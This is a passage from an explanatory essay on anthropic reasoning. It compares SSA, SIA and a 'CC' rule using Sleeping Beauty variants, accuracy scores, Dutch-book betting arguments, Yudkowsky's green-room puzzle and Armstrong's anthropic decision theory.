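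SSA can make this division precise if it counts observers by branch weight. Its factor is the chance that anyone exists multiplied by the expected proportion of live centres. In the ten tosses, someone is certain to exist on both theories, and the weighted proportion is 1/1,024 on many worlds, as on one world, so the odds stay even. In the origin-of-life case, the chance that anyone exists is one in a million on the one-world theory and nearly 1 on many worlds, which gives Baxter's million to one in favour of many worlds. Extending Greaves's rule to this case would give even odds instead, because lifeless branches would be assigned a share of the credence before anyone looked. But her rule starts from someone who cares about her successors, and no such person existed before life began.

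Baxter still needs a reason to apply his argument to life but not to other unlikely events. Someone could equally ask why anybody at all sees ten heads in a row, and answer that many worlds makes this unsurprising. That would bring back Naïve Confirmation. His best reason is that without life there would be no evidence of any kind. Bradley discusses a similar suggestion from the philosopher Huw Price, that if an experimenter survives on only one branch, her survival would support many worlds. Bradley doubts this because, for all she could know in advance, hers might have been the branch without a survivor. The same reply to Baxter would be that our branch might have been lifeless, which works only if "our branch" can refer to a branch with nobody on it.

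## Can bets or accuracy scores decide between the rules?

Intuitions about evidence have not settled which rule is right, so some philosophers compare the rules by their results. They ask how accurate people's beliefs would be under each rule, or how much money people would win by betting on those beliefs.

The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Squaring the difference rewards people for stating their actual credence. Someone who is 70% confident expects her lowest score from stating 0.7, but if the score were the plain difference, she would expect her lowest score from stating 1.

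*Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Kierland and Monton, 2003) applies squared error to problems like Sleeping Beauty. Let h be Beauty's credence in heads. Heads leads to one waking, with an error of (1 − h)², and tails leads to two, each with an error of h². The expected total error is 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h², which is lowest when h is 1/3. If she instead averages the error over the wakings in each world, the second term becomes 1/2 × h² and the best credence is 1/2.

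### Three ways to count the same errors

Kierland and Monton's method gives three answers instead of two when we extend it to the even split, which is not one of their cases. Let x be the credence that everyone who sees red gives the many-observer theory. The many-observer theory has probability 1/2, and its five red-seers each have an error of (1 − x)². The coin theory's red world has probability 1/4, and its one red-seer has an error of x². People who see green have a separate credence, so x doesn't affect their errors and we can leave them out.

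Every way of counting then gives an expected error of the form A(1 − x)² + Bx². Its slope is −2A(1 − x) + 2Bx, which is zero when x = A ÷ (A + B).

| How to count the errors | A | B | Best credence | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add them up over everyone who sees red | 1/2 × 5 = 5/2 | 1/4 | 10/11 | SIA |
| Average over all observers in each world | 1/2 × 5/10 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | SSA |
| Average over the red-seers in each world that has any | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | CC |

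The same match holds in other cases because each row multiplies the error in a world by the world's prior and by the confirmation factor of one of the three rules. That factor is the number of live centres in the world, the proportion of its centres that are live, or 1 if any are live.

Each rule therefore wins by its own count and loses by the other two:

| Expected error | Credence 1/2 (SSA) | Credence 2/3 (CC) | Credence 10/11 (SIA) |
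|---|---|---|---|
| Added up over red-seers | 0.688 | 0.389 | 0.227 |
| Averaged over all observers | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.209 |
| Averaged over red-seers | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.211 |

The two averages agree when Sleeping Beauty first wakes, because any of her wakings might be the present one. They differ once she learns that it is Monday. Averaging over all the wakings in each world then makes 2/3 the best credence in heads, which is Lewis's answer. Averaging over only the wakings that might still be the present one keeps the best credence at 1/2, which is the double-halfer's answer.

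Accuracy scores can't decide between the rules until somebody defends using either the total or the average. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Builes quotes, finds both reasonable and has trouble imagining an argument that would favour one.

### Is one count correct?

Builes tries to give such an argument. In his variant of Sleeping Beauty, tails leads to the creation of a perfect duplicate, who wakes on Tuesday in Beauty's place. Beauty herself now wakes only once however the coin lands, so the credence in heads that minimises her own total error is 1/2, not 1/3 as in the original case. The only relevant difference is who wakes on Tuesday, and Builes holds that rational belief can't depend on that. In his view, you should care only about the error of your present beliefs, and since you don't know which moment is the present, you should estimate that error by averaging over all the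 moments it might be.

This is a good objection to adding up only your own errors. But you could instead add up the errors of everybody in your position, and that total gives 1/3 with or without the duplicate. To estimate your present error, Builes also needs a probability for each world, and he uses the coin's chance of 1/2. A thirder would use 1/3 for heads and find that a credence of 1/3 minimises her expected present error. The argument for averaging therefore assumes that waking up doesn't change the probability of heads, which is the point in dispute.

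Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, evaluates ways of updating by how accurate Beauty can expect, on Sunday, that they will make her. If only Monday morning counted, the best update would leave her 50% confident of heads and certain that it was Monday. That certainty would be badly wrong on Tuesday if the coin landed tails, so Schwarz counts every waking at which the new beliefs would occur. He argues that, when these wakings are counted correctly, she should still wake on Monday with a credence of 1/2 in heads.

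Schwarz nevertheless agrees with the thirders that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3. He thinks the two standards conflict because Beauty will inevitably lose information, and the best policy for someone with that limitation may not be to match her beliefs to her present evidence. His method judges an update from the beliefs she held on Sunday. If the observers in the even split come into existence with their eyes shut, they have no earlier beliefs to use in this way.

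Azhar and colleagues defend typicality by counting the people who are right. They borrow an example from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everybody at a conference wears a hat and must bet £100 on its colour without seeing it. 80% of the hats are white and 20% are black. If everybody bets on white, 80% of them win, compared with about half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of the people who always bet on white will have made money.

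In the scientific version, many observers measure the same quantity with an error of about 1%. Those who assume they are typical have a 95% chance that their best estimate is within 2% of the truth. Those who assume that their own measurements tend to be 10% too high, and correct for it, have a chance of about three in a quadrillion.

These examples count against assuming without a reason that you are atypical, but they don't help us choose between SIA and SSA. The number of people at the conference is fixed, and the calculation about measurements assumes that we know which universe is actual, so whatever maximises the number of people who are right also maximises the fraction. Azhar and colleagues mention both.

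In the even split, the two goals give different results. Suppose everyone who sees red has to name a theory. If they all name the many-observer theory, the expected number of correct answers is 1/2 × 5 = 5/2. If they all name the coin theory, it is 1/4. But the expected fraction of a world's observers who see red and answer correctly is 1/4 whichever theory they name. The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference weights a theory's possible universes by their numbers of observers, and Azhar and colleagues give a separate argument for that weighting.

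*What to optimize when guessing right for a higher percentage of people* considers what would happen if people acted on their beliefs. It returns to the 99% reliable test of hypothesis X, in the version where the population is 99 times larger if X is false. After the first result, X has a probability of 99% under SSA and 50% under SIA. Each planet can then try an experiment that will provide unlimited energy if its people are right about X and make them all horribly sick if they are wrong. Followers of SSA go ahead, while followers of SIA may decline. According to the post, SIA's policy is correct here. The same number of planets see the first result whether X is true or false, so as many would suffer if X is false as would benefit if it is true.

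The author is less happy with SIA if X starts with a probability of 90% and no test is available. SIA lowers that probability to 8.3%, so people act as though X were false, although there is a 90% chance that this will make everyone who exists sick. The author recommends caring about both the number and the percentage of people who get things right.

The post also uses percentages to defend SSA's strange advice to Adam. Suppose every generation follows SSA and expects to be the last, and each is many times larger than the one before. The last generation then contains most of the people who ever lived, so most people were right, even though every generation except the last was wrong.

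### Bets that guarantee a loss

Betting arguments depend on finding a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone who knows the whole arrangement would accept one at a time, but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, shows that in Sleeping Beauty the result depends on how Beauty makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice brings about, while under evidential decision theory she considers everything her choice is evidence for, including what she does on the other day, since she will reason the same way both times.

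Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty makes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she makes another, which wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A few extra cents make each bet attractive. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she is down about $5 either way.

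A halfer who follows causal decision theory can be exploited this way, because each waking bet looks fair to her by itself. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory refuses the waking bets. She realises that accepting means losing twice if the coin landed tails, so she values accepting at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −$5.

Briggs gives the reverse case against thirders. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Beauty again loses about $5 however the coin lands. An evidential thirder accepts the waking bet because she counts the $5 twice, which gives an expected value of 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, not counting the extra few cents. A causal thirder counts it once, gets −$3.33 and refuses.

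| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | loses about $5 | safe |
| Thirder | safe | loses about $5 |

Briggs proves that the two safe combinations are immune to every Dutch book of this kind, given some assumptions about the bets. People with either combination also accept the same bets, so nobody could tell from their betting which credence they had. Halpern's earlier Dutch book against thirders fails because it requires deception. Beauty loses only if the bookmaker makes the second offer on Monday alone, and if she knew that, she could infer the day from the offer.

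The rules that Briggs compares are SIA and CC, and the even split lets us add SSA. Suppose that experimenters offer everyone who sees red a ticket that pays £1 if the many-observer theory is true, and that these people care about their combined winnings. At a price of p, a plan to buy has an expected profit of 1/2 × 5 × (1 − p) − 1/4 × p, which is positive if p is less than 10/11 of a pound. These are the highest prices they would pay after seeing red:

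| Rule | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10/11 | 50/51 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| CC | 2/3 | 10/11 |

SIA matches the plan when people follow causal decision theory, CC matches it when they follow evidential decision theory, and SSA matches it with neither. If people instead cared about the average winnings of everyone in their world, including those who saw green, the best plan would be to buy at any price below 1/2. SSA still wouldn't match the plan, even though its credence is 1/2, because one person's ticket adds only a tenth of its profit to the average if there are ten observers but takes its full price off the average if there is one. People using SSA would therefore buy only below 1/11 with causal decision theory and below 1/3 with evidential decision theory. SIA with causal decision theory and CC with evidential decision theory would match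 this plan too.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) studies a wider range of decisions. If the payoffs from separate choices simply add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her total expected payout, and a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. The paper also discusses a more complex game in which payoffs don't simply add up. James Shaw, who devised the game, argues that the halfer chooses correctly in it and the thirder doesn't, whichever decision theory they use. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists whom Briggs's result seemed to protect.

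### Green rooms and red rooms

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a puzzle in which the payoffs don't add up in this simple way. Experimenters make twenty copies of you and toss a fair coin. On heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenters ask everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. They make the transfer only if all the green-room copies say yes, and they punish any disagreement severely.

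On heads, the transfer brings the copies 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 in total. On tails, it brings them 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Before the toss, a plan to say yes has an expected value of

1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × (−52) = −$20,

so you would want all your copies to refuse. Now you wake in a green room. The population is twenty either way, so SIA and SSA both raise the probability of heads to 90%. The expected value of saying yes becomes

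0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60,

and every copy in a green room has reason to accept a deal that they all wanted to refuse beforehand.

CC agrees with the plan because it leaves heads at 1/2, since someone wakes in a green room either way. But the same puzzle arises without copies. Twenty strangers could each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either eighteen green and two red or the reverse. Anyone who drew green would ordinarily be 90% confident that the bucket was the mostly green one, and it would be odd to give up that inference because of a bet.

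The conflict comes from how the experimenters collect the answers. Suppose they pick one of the twenty people at random and ask her only if her room is green. She then decides 90% of the time on heads and 10% of the time on tails. A plan to say yes is now worth 1/2 × 0.9 × 12 − 1/2 × 0.1 × 52 = +$2.80, so saying yes is the better choice, as it is with a 90% credence in heads. In the original puzzle, someone in a green room always decides, whichever way the coin lands, so the losing decision on tails is as likely as the profitable one on heads.

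You can also keep the 90% probability of heads but divide responsibility for the result equally among the people in green rooms. Each person's share is then 12/18 of a dollar on heads and −52/2 dollars on tails. Saying yes has an expected value of 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, so each person refuses, as planned.

### Deciding without choosing a rule

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that responsibility for joint decisions affects what people do, whichever rule they follow. He therefore proposes making decisions without self-locating probabilities. Anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the fact that identical people will choose alike, and what those people value. In effect, everyone carries out the plan they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

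His main example is a coupon that pays £1 on tails, which Beauty can buy at each waking for £x. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, the expected value is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages the gains over her wakings, the expected value is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so she should buy at any price below £1/2. We would expect a thirder to pay up to £2/3 and a halfer up to £1/2, but the difference here comes only from what Beauty values.

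A selfish person's limit can be either £2/3 or £1/2. Suppose heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, and gives no value to a heads world where Snow White exists instead, the coupon is worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) to her, and her limit is £2/3. If she identifies with whichever woman exists on heads, the coupon is worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), and her limit is £1/2.

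Armstrong also finds a counterpart to the reference class problem. Someone who values average welfare has to say whose welfare goes into the average, just as a defender of SSA has to say who belongs in the reference class. If Beauty includes other people in the average, her limit rises with their number, from £1/2 with none to £4/7 with one and nearly £2/3 with a great many.

Since the same bets can result from different combinations of belief, values and decision theory, Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. His argument shows that betting behaviour can't reveal the correct credence, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that SIA and SSA have independent justifications as accounts of what the evidence supports, and that working badly with evidential decision theory is no objection to them. The post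 accepts that someone might reject such updates because they make no sense as responses to evidence, but says that this would be a different argument.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) instead starts from the plan that was best beforehand and asks whether causal decision theorists could always follow it if they changed their self-locating beliefs. One version lets them assign credences to their future actions as well as to the state they are in. Even if beliefs chosen this way led to excellent decisions, that would not be evidence that they were true.

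Someone in a green room can refuse the deal, as planned, and still wonder how the coin landed. If everyone in a green room guesses heads, 90% of the guesses will be right over many repetitions, but all the right guesses will come from the half of the repetitions in which the coin landed heads.
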